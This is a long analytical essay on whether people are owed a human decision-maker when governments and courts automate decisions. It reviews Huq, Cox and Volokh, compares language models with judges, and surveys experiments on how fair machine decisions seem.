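The royal commission on Robodebt later called for a consistent legal framework for automation in government, and the Attorney-General is leading work on one. The consultation ended in January 2025. As of November 2026, the government had not announced when a draft would appear, according to a Vietnamese news report, Tin Tức TTXVN's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* (2026).

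Two bills treat discretion in nearly opposite ways. Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced one in September 2026. It would prevent agencies from automating discretionary judgements, with some exceptions, according to the machine-written summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026). It was still before the House of Representatives in November. The other, a government bill on disability support, would let computers make "evaluative determinations". The explanatory memorandum defines these to include exercising a discretion and forming a state of mind, iTnews reports. Ed Santow, a former Human Rights Commissioner, objects that an automated decision under this bill would be harder to review.

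If parliament passes the disability bill, a computer's refusal of support could be a valid decision in Australian law even though no official had reached a conclusion about the claim. The legislation would resolve the majority's worry in *Pintarich* but not Dorfman and Harel's. They could accept that parliament had made the refusal binding and still deny that anyone had decided the claim in the public's name.

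## Is there only a right to a better decision?

In 2018, under community pressure, the city of Flint, Michigan, stopped using a program that predicted which of its water pipes were defective. The people who took over found defective pipes far less often. Huq mentions the episode as one sign of public unease about machines. But a resident also has a complaint if their defective pipe stayed in the ground because the city preferred human judgement.

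Her complaint suggests a general reply to the complaint about the decider. Perhaps people are owed the best decision available, and a human should make it only where humans decide better. Huq defends a view of this kind for decisions by the state. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, restated it in *A Right to a Better Decision* (The Regulatory Review, 2024). If they are right, the complaint about the decider is only a complaint about mistakes, bias or missing reasons, and it should disappear once a machine does better than a human on all of these.

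### Huq's search for a ground

Huq argues that no machine decides without human involvement, because people choose the type of model and the data it learns from, and they maintain it afterwards. Someone who asks for a human decision must therefore want human judgement at a particular moment, after the machine has classified her, and a defender of the right to a human decision has to explain why that moment matters.

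Accuracy is one possible reason for a right to a human decision. No court can guarantee every defendant a correct verdict, and American constitutional law requires only that a procedure keep errors acceptably rare across many cases. Huq thinks machines often meet this standard better than people do. He cites research on domestic violence arraignments which estimated that replacing judges' decisions with a model's could cut the rate of repeat offending among released defendants from 20% to 10%. He also notes that some researchers doubt whether anyone can predict violence by individuals. If such predictions are accurate, though, an interest in accuracy supports a right to a machine's decision.

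Huq next considers the person judged, who may want to take part in the decision. American defendants may choose their own lawyer or represent themselves, even when doing so doesn't improve their chances. But most let a lawyer speak for them, and Huq infers that the law protects the choice of a representative more than personal involvement. This inference is shaky, because a defendant who speaks through a lawyer still expects a judge to listen.

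A person subject to an automated decision may also want a human to catch the machine's errors. In a passage quoted in The Regulatory Review, Huq answers that a flawed tool calls for a better machine decision "rather than a reliably unreliable human one". That is sensible advice to an agency, but improving the tool later does not help someone who needs a wrong decision corrected now. Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, was refused federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. A conscientious employee looked into the result and found the error.

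Huq disputes the idea that the state owes everyone a reasoned decision about her own case. He points out that police stop people in the street, and the Supreme Court declines to hear appeals, without giving reasons. Many human decisions fail to consider the individual either. A rule encoded in advance can also protect people from an official's whims, much as a published opinion commits a court to treating later cases alike. As for dignity, he argues that a rushed and powerful stranger can humiliate people more than a computer does.

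Finally, Huq considers how machine decisions affect society, especially who holds power, and finds no basis for the right there either.

Huq argues that none of these interests justifies a *general* right to a human decision. Several of them together might still justify one in a criminal trial, where accuracy, participation and individual attention all matter. Huq expects that the constitutional right to a jury would stop a machine from deciding guilt, but he treats this only as evidence of a widely shared moral intuition.

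### What a well-calibrated decision would be

Huq proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a right to a human one. People could enforce this right in court, and it would incorporate due process, privacy and equality. He also thinks that employers should not use machines to evaluate staff when nothing measurable tracks how well they do their jobs, and that nobody should use machines for decisions that call for ethical judgement. Coglianese adds that agencies should design their systems thoughtfully, test them before use and audit them repeatedly. He expects that people may one day demand a right to a machine decision.

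In statistics, a risk score is well calibrated if its predicted probabilities match the actual rates, so about 10% of the defendants given a 10% risk of reoffending should reoffend. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review research on the risk scores used in criminal courts and find that very few validation studies report any measure of calibration. A judge asked to enforce Huq's right today would often lack this basic measure of the score in question.

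Good calibration would not settle whether the score was fair, either. Suppose a score sorts defendants into high-risk and low-risk classes, and in both of the groups below, exactly 60% of the high-risk defendants and 20% of the low-risk ones would reoffend (the numbers are invented).

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled high-risk | 50 | 20 |
| Labelled low-risk | 50 | 80 |
| Would not reoffend | 60 | 72 |
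| Would not reoffend but labelled high-risk | 20 (33%) | 8 (11%) |

The score means the same thing in each group, so it is perfectly calibrated. Yet a harmless member of group A is three times as likely as a harmless member of group B to be labelled high-risk. Changing the labels to equalise those rates would spoil the calibration. Huq acknowledges that no tool can equalise all the common measures of error at once, and points out that human judges face the same conflict. That is a fair answer to someone who wants to go back to human judges, but the designers of a "well-calibrated" system still have to decide which kind of fairness to give up.

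### Judging the judge by the opinion

After a bail decision, we can at least see whether a released defendant is arrested again, but for most legal questions nothing happens later to show that the answer was right. *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), by the American law professor Eugene Volokh, proposes judging a machine judge by how persuasive its written opinions are. Evaluators would compare them with opinions by human judges without knowing who wrote which. The machine would have to match only the ordinary judges it might replace, not the best ones, a standard Volokh calls the Ordinary Schlub Criterion. No one would have to establish that the machine understood the law.

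This was speculative in 2019. Cox (2026) reports in *Hardwiring Hercules?* that by 2024 the lawyer Adam Unikowsky had given real Supreme Court briefs to the language model Claude and declared it capable of serving as a justice. Other legal scholars disagree that such systems are good enough even to help judges interpret texts.

Volokh's test appeals to the person judged because the opinion is usually all she sees of a judge's thinking. Its weakness is that a capable language model may be able to write a persuasive opinion for either side. Lawyers can do that too, but we expect a judge to write for the side she has concluded is right. If a system picks the winner by one process and writes the opinion by another, the evaluators are judging how well it writes. They could partly correct for this by also reading the system's opinion for the losing side. If they found both equally persuasive, they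 would have learned very little about whether the system had picked the right winner.

### Whether machines should face a stricter test

A defender of machines can answer that human judges also reach results in ways they cannot fully report. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), Zerilli, Knott and colleagues suspect that critics hold machines to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent people are. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

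1. Much human decision-making is opaque, even to the person deciding.
2. We nevertheless accept human explanations given in terms of beliefs and aims, and nobody asks for an account of the judge's neurons.
3. Explanations of that kind are enough for justifying a decision to other people.
4. So we should ask machines for explanations at the same level, and should not usually require an account of their inner workings.

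Huq similarly points out that science has no accepted theory of how thought arises in the brain, yet people work out each other's beliefs well enough to get along.

Günther and Kasirzadeh replied in *Algorithmic and human decision making: for a double standard of transparency* (2022). They hold that algorithms should sometimes meet a higher standard than people, and apply this to automated driving. If a driver says she braked because she saw a child, we can predict much of what she will do at the next crossing, because we see children in much the same way. The same explanation tells us less about a car's vision system. Huq himself notes that tiny changes to an image can make such systems classify it as something else entirely. An accurate explanation of what the car "saw" at one crossing may therefore be useless for predicting what it will do at the next.

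One judge's odd habit affects the people who come before her, while a fault in a model can affect everyone in every court that uses it. Engineers can also inspect and repair a program, so it is reasonable to ask them for details that no judge could give about her own brain.

These seem good reasons for a stricter test, at least where a model is widely used or behaves unlike a person. They give less support to the objection that a machine decided the case, because a machine might still pass a stricter test, and someone who objected only to its opacity would then have no objection left.

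### The judge who tosses a coin

Cox gives a more surprising reason to doubt that human judges explain themselves better. She thinks a judge can know exactly why she decided as she did, have good reasons, and still be right to leave them out of her opinion. Her argument doesn't depend on hidden prejudice or on how little we know about the brain.

This can happen because of normative uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what one ought to do. It can remain after every fact is known. Cox assumes that it makes sense to say a judge should have decided differently, that a conscientious judge tries to decide as she should, and that judges act, or ought to act, rationally. Her example is an imaginary lawsuit, *Primo v. Turner*.

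An empty self-driving car is speeding towards a crowded junction where a van full of students has broken down. Turner, a security researcher, can hack the car's software, but she can only make it swerve right, into a cyclist named Primo. She does so and saves the people at the junction. Primo sues her for his injuries, and Turner asks the court to dismiss the case because she acted out of necessity.

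The judge, Hugh Mann, finds two theories of what he should do equally plausible. According to one, necessity doesn't excuse Turner from paying damages, because she used Primo's body as a mere means to save others. According to the other, saving the public is a complete defence, and any exception would badly distort the law. On either theory, the case is important and the right answer is obvious.

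Cox says that he may rationally toss a coin. Suppose it favours Turner. He now has to choose between an opinion that gives only the legal argument for her (ruling B) and one that also mentions the coin (ruling B*). We can score each ruling 1 if a theory counts it as right and 0 if it counts it as obviously wrong:

| Ruling | Theory favouring Primo (50%) | Theory favouring Turner (50%) | Expected score |
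|---|---|---|---|
| A: Primo wins, because Turner used him as a means | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B: Turner wins, because necessity is a complete defence | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B*: as B, but the judge admits to the coin | 0 | 0 | 0 |

B* is wrong under both theories, because it treats the case as a toss-up when the case is clear under each. The judge doesn't know which theory is right, but he can be sure that B* is wrong. So he issues ruling B, and his opinion is not an aligned explanation, because it leaves out what actually led him to that ruling.

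Cox's argument doesn't depend on the coin. She imagines that the judge instead breaks the tie by asking which party can better afford the loss. By admitting this, he would suggest that people may be used as a means as long as they have good health insurance. She argues that the same problem arises when a judge leans towards one theory or settles his uncertainty in a more sophisticated way. She concludes that the demand for aligned explanations doesn't favour human judges, because even an ideal judge would often fail to meet it.

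### Does the coin prove so much?

Much of the argument depends on the zeros in the last row. Under a theory of judging that gives candour enough weight, an honest opinion might be only partly wrong. Suppose B* scored 0.9 under the theory favouring Turner and, for its honesty, 0.2 under the theory favouring Primo. Its expected score would be 0.55, and the judge should admit to using the coin. Cox anticipates a similar objection and replies that theories of judging cannot be adjusted to fit every case, so a judge will eventually face one in which the candid opinion is not acceptable under any plausible theory. She is probably right, but how often this happens depends on how much weight the theories give candour, and judges do sometimes admit that a case is close.

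Ruling B is also closer to the truth than "not aligned" suggests. The judge would not have accepted a coin toss that could favour Turner unless he thought the argument from necessity was as likely as not to be correct. That argument contributed to his decision, although it didn't settle it, so Primo can appeal against it knowing that it mattered. The bank in the earlier example blamed a change of job that its formula ignored, so its applicant would be wasting her time contesting that reason.

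Grant and colleagues' coin-tossing judge fully explained his decision, but he wronged the defendant because he had not considered the defendant's claims. Judge Mann, by contrast, considers everything carefully and then conceals his use of a coin. Primo might reasonably be angrier with Mann than with a judge who had simply believed in the necessity defence. If so, Primo was hoping for a decision that rested entirely on reasons, and Cox argues that an honest and rational human cannot always supply one.

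Her argument is awkward for anyone who wants a human judge for the sake of better explanations. The bank's two-factor formula always gives an aligned explanation, so by that standard it does better than Judge Mann. Cox would answer that such a simple program couldn't judge a case like Primo's, and that systems sophisticated enough to try are opaque. That seems true for now. But where an interpretable model is good enough for the job, the demand for aligned explanations is a reason to prefer the machine.

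### When nobody is sure what "better" means

Cox argues that the same uncertainty also counts against the defenders of machines, because a right to a better decision is little comfort when people don't know what would make a decision better. Someone who builds a machine usually has to give it rules or a goal before it decides its first case. The builder is tempted to pick the most plausible theory and have the machine apply it consistently. Cox calls her example of such a machine Chief Justice Robot, and she finds two mistakes in how it decides.

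Suppose a robot knows only the theory its designers chose, and under that theory a ruling for either side is equally acceptable. Under a rival theory that is nearly as plausible, ruling for the defendant would be wrong. Ruling for the plaintiff is clearly safer because it is acceptable under both theories, but the robot may still rule for the defendant.

The other mistake is to ignore how much is at stake. Cox describes a case in which the designers are at least 90% confident in their theory, which implies that ruling for the plaintiff would be a minor mistake. The rival theory implies that ruling for the defendant would be a huge one. Suppose the minor mistake does 1 unit of harm and the huge one does 50. At 90% confidence, the expected harm of ruling for the plaintiff is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and that of ruling for the defendant is 0.1 × 50 = 5. The robot should therefore rule for the plaintiff,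 even though its designers think the defendant is probably right. The same holds at that confidence level whenever the huge mistake is more than nine times as bad as the minor one.

For example, the managers of a benefits office might be fairly sure that claimants who miss an appointment should lose a payment, but worry a little that it is seriously wrong to do this to someone who was in hospital. If they program only the view they find more likely, the computer will stop the payment every time a claimant misses an appointment because she was in hospital. An official with the same doubts would pay her, because making a needless payment is better than risking a serious wrong.

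One reply is that the computer could be programmed with the doubts too, by giving it both theories, a probability for each, and a figure for how bad each mistake would be. Cox answers that this is much harder than it looks, because rival moral or legal theories may share no scale for comparing their mistakes. The figure of 50 was invented, and a defender of strict deadlines could reject it. But the official who pays the sick claimant also makes this comparison without a scale. Her advantage is that she can consider the claimant's circumstances when she makes it.

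The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote a standard textbook on artificial intelligence, describe a different remedy, which is to design machines to be uncertain about what people want. Such a machine acts cautiously and asks questions. Cox welcomes the idea and observes that it brings humans back into the decision. A benefits program of this kind would hold back the letter to the hospital patient and ask someone what to do.

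Her objection therefore succeeds against a machine that applies one fixed theory to every case. It is less damaging to Huq, who never said that a better machine had to be certain of its goal, and who excluded ethically charged decisions from the start. He and Coglianese could accept everything Cox says and add that a better machine would refer uncertain cases to a person. But Cox shows that Huq's exclusion needs firmer support. It rested partly on the inability of machines in 2020 to imitate moral reasoning, and language models now do so about as competently as a philosophy undergraduate. Uncertainty about what is right gives him a reason to keep the exclusion however well machines imitate moral reasoning.

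Another difficulty is deciding what makes a decision "better". Tasioulas thinks a criminal sentence is worth more when it comes from someone who can answer for it. If that counts towards how good a decision is, the better decision in a criminal court may be the human one, and the right to a better decision would then coincide with the right to a human one. If it doesn't count, someone has to show why, and comparing error rates cannot do that. Huq tests each proposed interest and finds it insufficient. This method can succeed, but it has to be applied to answerability as well, because calling the result a right to a "better" decision doesn't show that answerability is irrelevant.

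### Giving machines and judges the same cases

Experiments in which language models and judges decide the same case show that whether the model's decision is better depends heavily on the measure. In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran used GPT-4o to repeat other researchers' experiment, in which 31 American federal judges had decided an appeal in a simulated war crimes case. The experiment varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. The judges were influenced by sympathy for the defendant. GPT-4o followed precedent and sympathy had little effect on its decisions, as had been true of law students in the same experiment. Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make it behave more like the judges, with little success.

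*Silicon Formalism* (2026) gave GPT-5 a test that 61 federal judges had taken, about which state's law governed a car accident. GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer every time, compared with 52% of the time for the judges. Neither GPT-5 nor the judges favoured the more sympathetic party.

If a better judge is one who follows the law as written, GPT-5 did much better than the judges. The judges could be defended as using discretion to avoid a harsh or silly result. That is believable in the war crimes case, where they at least responded to something about the defendant. It is less believable in the car accident case, because sympathy did not explain their departures from the law, and they scored about the same as if they had tossed a coin between two answers.

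The comparison also has limits. The judges were doing an exercise, with no real litigant and no fear of reversal. They did it years before the models, which may have been trained on the published studies. Where the law sets a vague standard rather than a firm rule, the "correct" answer is partly the experimenters' judgement. The results are good evidence that a language model can apply a stated rule more consistently than many judges do, but they don't establish whether a court should want that in a hard case, which is what Judge Mann was unsure about.

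Predictions of reoffending offer a firmer benchmark, though the results are less clear. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that six risk tools used before trial scored between 0.64 and 0.73 on a common measure of how well they separate people who reoffend from people who don't. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Plain accuracy would be misleading, because if fewer than 5% of defendants reoffend, a program that predicts nobody will is right more than 95% of the time.

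Studies comparing such tools with judges have had mixed results, partly because both methods of comparison are flawed. In laboratory studies, people receive only the few facts the program does, so they miss anything a judge might learn from a defendant's remorse in court, but they also avoid some of what misleads judges, such as fatigue. Real court records don't show what the defendants who stayed in jail would have done if released. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi add that choosing how much risk justifies detention is a normative matter. Two courts could use the same excellent tool, one jailing everyone above a 20% risk and the other everyone above 45%, and data on reoffending would not show which court was treating defendants better.

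### How much to settle in advance

Cox instead asks how much one should decide at once, which she calls the scope of choice. For example, one can plan a week's meals or order each dinner as it comes. A machine with fixed rules or a fixed goal settles thousands of cases in advance. She thinks this is probably right for self-driving cars, since nobody has time to deliberate before a crash, and human drivers also rely on rules such as not swerving for squirrels. That rule will fail when a kangaroo appears, but kangaroos may be rare enough for the rule to be worthwhile. Courts are different because deciding hard cases is part of their job.

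The choice can change the result even when nobody's views change. Cox adapts an example from work on courts with several judges, and a simple version goes like this. A judge must decide whether a builder owes damages, which requires both a valid contract and a breach of it. She finds three theories of contract law equally plausible:

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Damages? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
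| Theory 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Theory 3 | No | Yes | No |

If the judge takes the issues one at a time, two of the three theories support finding a contract and two support finding a breach, so the builder pays. If she considers the case as a whole, he owes nothing under two of the three. A programmer who automated her job would have to choose one of these procedures for every future case, and that choice would determine the outcome of some of them.

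A human judge can change her approach when a case calls for it, but people in similar cases may then get different results. Cox treats no rule as settling how to weigh that serious drawback, and she doesn't claim to know the right scope for any particular kind of decision. Her question also divides the cases differently from the complaint about the decider. The bank's clerk, forbidden to depart from the formula, has as much settled in advance as the computer, while a program that stops to ask about the cancelled standing order leaves something open. An applicant who wants someone to consider what the formula omitted has a reason to prefer that program to the clerk.

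## Do explanations make people find machine decisions as fair as human ones?

An applicant with good reason to prefer the more flexible program may still feel that the clerk would have treated her more fairly. Researchers have tested such feelings with experiments that resemble the comparison of the bank's two branches. They describe the same decision to large groups of people, tell some that a human made it and others that a machine did, vary the explanation, and ask everyone how fair the decision was. If a good explanation answered the complaint that a machine decided, people would rate explained machine decisions just as fair as explained human ones.

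Most of these experiments measure procedural fairness, the fairness of how a decision was reached, apart from its outcome. Psychologists have studied it in human institutions since the 1970s and have found that people think a procedure is fairer when the person affected can speak and when the decision-maker gives reasons. It was much less clear whether either would help when a machine made the decision.

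### A robot judge with a flowchart

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) ran two large experiments on this question in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*. In September 2020 they recruited 1,710 people, chosen to match the American population in age, gender, race and politics. Each participant read one of three stories about John Smith, a 25-year-old. In the first, he wanted a refund for a $2,500 camera with a smudge on the lens. In the second, he wanted bail after the police found four pounds of marijuana in his car. In the third, he wanted a light sentence for manslaughter after a bank teller died of a heart attack while he was robbing her. He lost in every story, and in the manslaughter story he got the maximum sentence.

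Either a human or an algorithm decided John's case, and the stories described both as highly competent. Some participants read that John had a hearing. If an algorithm was deciding, he spoke to a computer that transcribed his words so that the algorithm could consider them and assess his credibility and emotions. Some participants read that the decision was interpretable because it followed a flowchart that anyone could use to see how much each factor mattered and how changing a factor would have affected the result. The others read that nobody could explain in simple terms how the decision was reached.

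Participants then rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7. Using an algorithm lowered the average rating by 0.466 points, an interpretable decision raised it by 0.305, and a hearing raised it by 0.297. The algorithm lowered ratings by 0.35 points for the refund and 0.56 for the sentence, but that difference could easily have been chance, so the experiment only weakly supports the idea that people mind a machine most when a court is punishing someone. The kind of case affected ratings more than whether a human or an algorithm decided it. A human judge's sentence scored 1.38 points higher than a human arbitrator's refusal of a refund, perhaps because people trust public courts more than private arbitration.

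In this first experiment, interpretability seemed to help the algorithm more than the human, by 0.43 points against 0.19. That hinted that explanations might narrow the gap, though it too could have been chance. Chen and colleagues therefore repeated the bail story in March 2021 with 5,086 people, which gave them about a 75% chance of detecting a difference of that size. The overall effects were close to the earlier ones: −0.578 for the algorithm, +0.295 for interpretability and +0.287 for a hearing. But the hint had gone. These are the average ratings implied by their estimates, with the gaps calculated before rounding:

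| Bail decision | Human judge | Algorithm | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not interpretable | 4.60 | 4.06 | 0.54 |
| Interpretable | 4.94 | 4.32 | 0.62 |
| No hearing | 4.59 | 4.08 | 0.52 |
| Hearing | 4.95 | 4.30 | 0.65 |

Interpretability made both the human and the algorithm seem fairer, but the gap between them stayed about the same. It rose from 0.54 to 0.62, an increase that could easily be due to chance. An algorithm that anyone could follow was still rated less fair (4.32) than a human whose reasoning nobody could describe (4.60).

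The algorithm was seen as about as fair as a human judge who offered neither safeguard only when it provided a hearing as well as an explanation. The two safeguards add 0.295 and 0.287 to its perceived fairness, for a total of 0.582, which almost exactly cancels the 0.578 penalty for being an algorithm. Chen and colleagues found no significant difference between the two. They call this algorithmic offsetting and think it could be useful, since many human decisions come with no hearing and no clear account, and a machine might provide both more cheaply. That is a fair point for a court choosing between a careful machine and a hurried judge. It doesn't do much to answer the objection that a machine decided the case, because people again see the human judge as fairer when both offer the same safeguards.

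More surprisingly, a hearing before the algorithm added 0.23 points, compared with 0.36 for the human judge, and the difference was not significant. It should have added nothing if people shared the view, which Fuller's and Waldron's arguments suggest, that nobody can be heard by a machine. Onlookers apparently don't regard such a hearing as a sham. They might be wrong, since their only evidence that the algorithm would consider what John said was that the story said so.

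Participants also knew about the flowchart only from the story. They never saw it, so they were rating an assurance that an explanation was possible. Chen and colleagues say explicitly that "interpretable" meant that people could trace how the result arose, not that anyone gave John a reason for it. The loan applicant would be in the same position if the bank told her that its formula was easy to follow but didn't show it to her or say why it had refused her the loan.

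### What people hold against the algorithm

Participants also rated how accurate the decider was, whether it had considered all the relevant facts, whether it understood John's perspective, and whether John would feel he had been able to put his case. Chen and colleagues used these ratings from the second experiment in a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect a particular belief accounts for. For example, beliefs about accuracy would account for the whole gap in perceived fairness if people who thought a human and an algorithm equally accurate also thought them equally fair.

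They estimated that accuracy accounted for 29.3% of the gap, thoroughness for 27.3%, understanding for 12.0% and voice for only 2.0%. They conclude that people rate the algorithm lower mainly because they doubt the quality of its decisions, and that the gap might close or even reverse where machines can be shown to decide better. This would support Huq's view, because it would mean that the popular objection to a machine deciding is largely an objection to mistakes.

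The percentages are less certain than they look. Chen and colleagues randomly assigned which decider each participant read about, but not what the participant believed about it. Participants rated fairness first, so someone who simply dislikes the idea of a robot judge may have called it unfair and then called it inaccurate to be consistent. Chen and colleagues adjusted for people's trust in legal authorities, but admit that their remaining assumption is strong and that the data cannot verify it. Accuracy also leaves most of the gap unexplained, since 0.42 of the 0.59 points remained when they set it aside.

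One way to check their optimism is to show people how well the machine does. Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023), in *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy Than Identical Human Assessments*, showed online participants a series of loan applicants' profiles, each with a forecast of whether the applicant would repay, and how the forecasts turned out. Some participants read that a statistical model had made the forecasts and others that a human analyst had, but the forecasts were identical. For half the participants in each group, the forecasts were biased against women.

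People rated the model's forecasts as less accurate, less fair and less interpretable than the analyst's. The difference appeared after they had seen a single wrong forecast and grew when the errors came from bias. Participants judged a biased analyst about as favourably as an unbiased model. So seeing the record did not remove the distrust, at least when the record contained errors, as any complete record will.

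The machine's lower rating for interpretability casts some doubt on the hope that explanations will close the gap. Participants had the same information about both forecasters and still found the human easier to understand. Perhaps they filled in the analyst's reasoning from their own experience, as we do when a driver says she braked for a child. If that is right, a machine's decision may need more explanation than a person's to seem equally clear.

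### Letters that mention the case

In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) used something closer to a real letter of refusal and got a different result. Their 4,250 participants were a sample of the German population aged 18 to 69, and each judged three official decisions. In one, an asylum seeker from Afghanistan wanted to move from a reception centre in Cologne to one in Hamburg, near his sister. In another, a mother wanted a place for her daughter at a bilingual daycare centre within walking distance of home. In the third, a student with a degree in business psychology had applied for a master's course in psychology.

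The letter about the decision either carried an official's signature or stated that the decision was fully automated. It also gave one of five kinds of reasons. In the daycare case, the least detailed letter said only that there was no place for the mother's child. The second said that the office also allocated places under "the applicable regulations", which added little information because every public office is supposed to do that. The third gave the general rule that places depend on the capacity of the chosen centres, with the aim of providing care close to home from the date requested. The last two gave this rule and a sentence about her case, saying either that none of her chosen centres had a place free or that she could have had an offer if she had considered centres further away.

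Participants rated the decision and how the office treated the applicant, each from 1 to 7, and Henning and Langenbach averaged the two ratings. The table shows how far each letter scored above or below a human's letter that gave no reasons. These differences are calculated from Henning and Langenbach's statistical model, which adjusts for age, gender, education and whether the participant had children.

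| Reasons in the letter | Human | Automated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −0.58 | 0.58 |
| "Applicable regulations" only | +0.40 | −0.28 | 0.68 |
| General rule | +0.34 | −0.10 | 0.44 |
| General rule and the cause in this case | +0.82 | +0.64 | 0.19 |
| General rule and a counterfactual | +0.74 | +0.53 | 0.21 |

A sentence about the applicant's own case reduced the gap by about two-thirds. An automated letter that gave the cause scored well above a human's letter that gave only the rule. For the university application, the remaining gap was only 0.06 points with a cause and 0.08 with a counterfactual. For the daycare place, it was 0.26 and 0.36, too large to attribute to chance. Henning and Langenbach found no sign that the human letters' scores were limited by the top of the scale.

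The experiments differ in country, kind of decision and measure of fairness, so any explanation of why reasons narrowed the gap in Germany but the flowchart did not in the United States is partly a guess. The most promising explanation seems to be the content of the reasons. The general rule in the German letters was the closest equivalent to the flowchart, and it also left most of the gap in place. A sentence about the centres a particular mother chose is some evidence that the system took her application into account. That may matter because doubts about thoroughness seemed to be part of what counted against the American algorithm. Length probably isn't the explanation, because the university letters contained a much longer rule than the others, and the rule alone still left a gap of more than 0.4 points.

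The German cases were also easy. Whether a daycare centre has a free place is a matter of counting, and few people would insist that a human do it. Henning and Langenbach say they don't know how well their letters would work where a decision calls for discretion or rests on correlations, as a bail decision does when it depends on a forecast. Individual reasons may answer the objection that a machine decided only when the decision takes little judgment. To find out, someone would have to write John Smith a letter about his own flight risk and compare how people respond to it from a judge and from an algorithm.

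The reference to applicable regulations also raised the ratings, by 0.40 points for the human and 0.30 for the automated system, even though the mother who gets that letter learns nothing new from it. The empty justification in the experiment that Wasserman Rozen and colleagues cited had a similar effect. So part of the effect of explanations on perceived fairness doesn't depend on their content.

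The form of a real explanation also seems to matter little. Overall, participants rated the cause and the counterfactual about equally, although they preferred the cause in the daycare case. Binns and colleagues found something similar when they followed their laboratory interviews with experiments on several styles of explanation. One style listed how strongly each factor had influenced the result, and another gave the most similar past case. The style mattered mainly when the same person saw several of them. When people saw only one style, differences between the stories masked any effect. A real applicant also usually sees only one style, because she gets a single letter, so a bank that chooses carefully between a list of contributions and a counterfactual may not make her feel any more fairly treated. The choice still affects what she can do next, which fairness ratings don't measure.

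Binns and colleagues tested only automated decisions, so their experiments cannot show whether an explanation makes people find a machine's decision as fair as a human's. The experiments do show that people have the same concerns about machines as they have about officials. Participants cared about whether the process was sound, whether the outcome was deserved and whether the person had been treated with dignity. Reflecting that a computer had made the decision sometimes eased these worries and sometimes raised them.

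That fits other evidence that people don't always prefer a human decision-maker. Henning and Langenbach mention studies in which people favoured automated decisions in traffic control, law enforcement and university admissions. But in their own university case, the human did better unless the letter gave individual reasons.

### When a human looks at the result

If people object to the lack of a human, a court could keep the algorithm but have a human make the final decision. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, tested this by asking 7,651 participants to judge the fairness of sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. A human made some of the decisions, an algorithm made others, and a human who had consulted the algorithm's recommendation made the rest. Having a human decide with the algorithm's advice eliminated the gap in perceived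 fairness between human and algorithmic decisions among White and conservative participants, and reduced it among Black liberals.

The Amsterdam Center for Law and Economics (ACLE, 2025) described an earlier version of the research in which some participants read about a judge who reviewed the case thoroughly and others about one who reviewed it briefly. The amount of scrutiny made little difference to how fair the procedure seemed.

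A smaller experiment supports the same conclusion. In *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (2026), 264 people rated a legal decision after learning that it came from a human, an AI system or the two together. They rated the AI judge's procedure and treatment of the person as less fair than a human judge's, but rated the combination similarly to a human judge.

Other research has produced mixed results. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) report in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* that two earlier studies found no significant difference in perceived fairness between full automation and a system with a human supervisor. Another study found that participants saw simple decisions as fairer when a human weighed the system's advice, but saw complex decisions as fairer only if they could compare the arrangements side by side.

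Their own study concerned a city that uses software to look for illegal holiday lets. They first interviewed 21 people who rent out property to holidaymakers and so might be judged by such a system. They then showed 223 participants different versions of it. Participants thought a human and a system together were more capable and more benevolent than the system alone, and possibly more principled. Higher ratings for capability and principle, but apparently not for benevolence, were associated with higher ratings for fairness. This agrees with the American finding that people worry more about whether a decider does the job properly than about whether it is sympathetic.

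Yurrita and colleagues also compared a system that applied fixed rules with one that estimated probabilities. The type of system made no clear difference, although one might expect people to trust fixed rules more because they are easier to follow. Whether participants agreed with the city's policy on holiday lets seemed to matter more. Those who did tended to think the decider had more integrity, and so to find the process fairer. As in the comparison of the clerk and the computer, some apparent complaints about the decider are objections to the rule being applied.

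Together, the flowchart experiments and the research on human involvement suggest that ordinary people hold the two complaints separately. An interpretable decision left the American gap intact, while a brief look from a judge removed it for most participants. This is only partly encouraging for defenders of human deciders. If people wanted somebody to bear the moral weight of John's sentence, or to consider what was unusual about him, a thorough review should have satisfied them far more than a glance did. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which token oversight makes a flawed system look legitimate. Participants could not tell whether the judge would catch the algorithm's mistakes, but they seem to have trusted her to do so.

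It is also unclear what people picture when they read the word "algorithm". Participants in 2020 and 2021 answered before ChatGPT existed, when few of them could have argued with a computer and got a sensible reply. Someone who reads about an AI judge today might imagine a chatbot, a risk score, or something from a film. The experiments published in 2026 still find that people rate a machine judge lower, so familiarity has not eliminated the gap. But a story about a man speaking into a transcription program is a poor test of whether people would feel heard by a system that questions them and answers their points. A better test would let participants argue a case of their own before a language model and before a person, with something at stake.

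### From ratings to reasons

These results matter in practice to courts and agencies. Research on human institutions has found that people obey the law partly because they think it fair, and that losing parties accept the result more readily when they feel fairly treated. An agency that automates its refusals might therefore save money on staff but lose some of it to appeals and evasion. Henning and Langenbach add that officials may reject a system that would have decided better because they expect the public to distrust it.

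Nobody knows how large the effect on behaviour would be, because the experiments asked people to rate decisions about somebody else, so no participant had anything to obey. In the second bail experiment, the decider and the interpretability of the decision together accounted for only about 3% of the variation in people's ratings. A difference of half a point on a seven-point scale could matter a good deal across a million tax assessments, or it could disappear once people received an actual bill.

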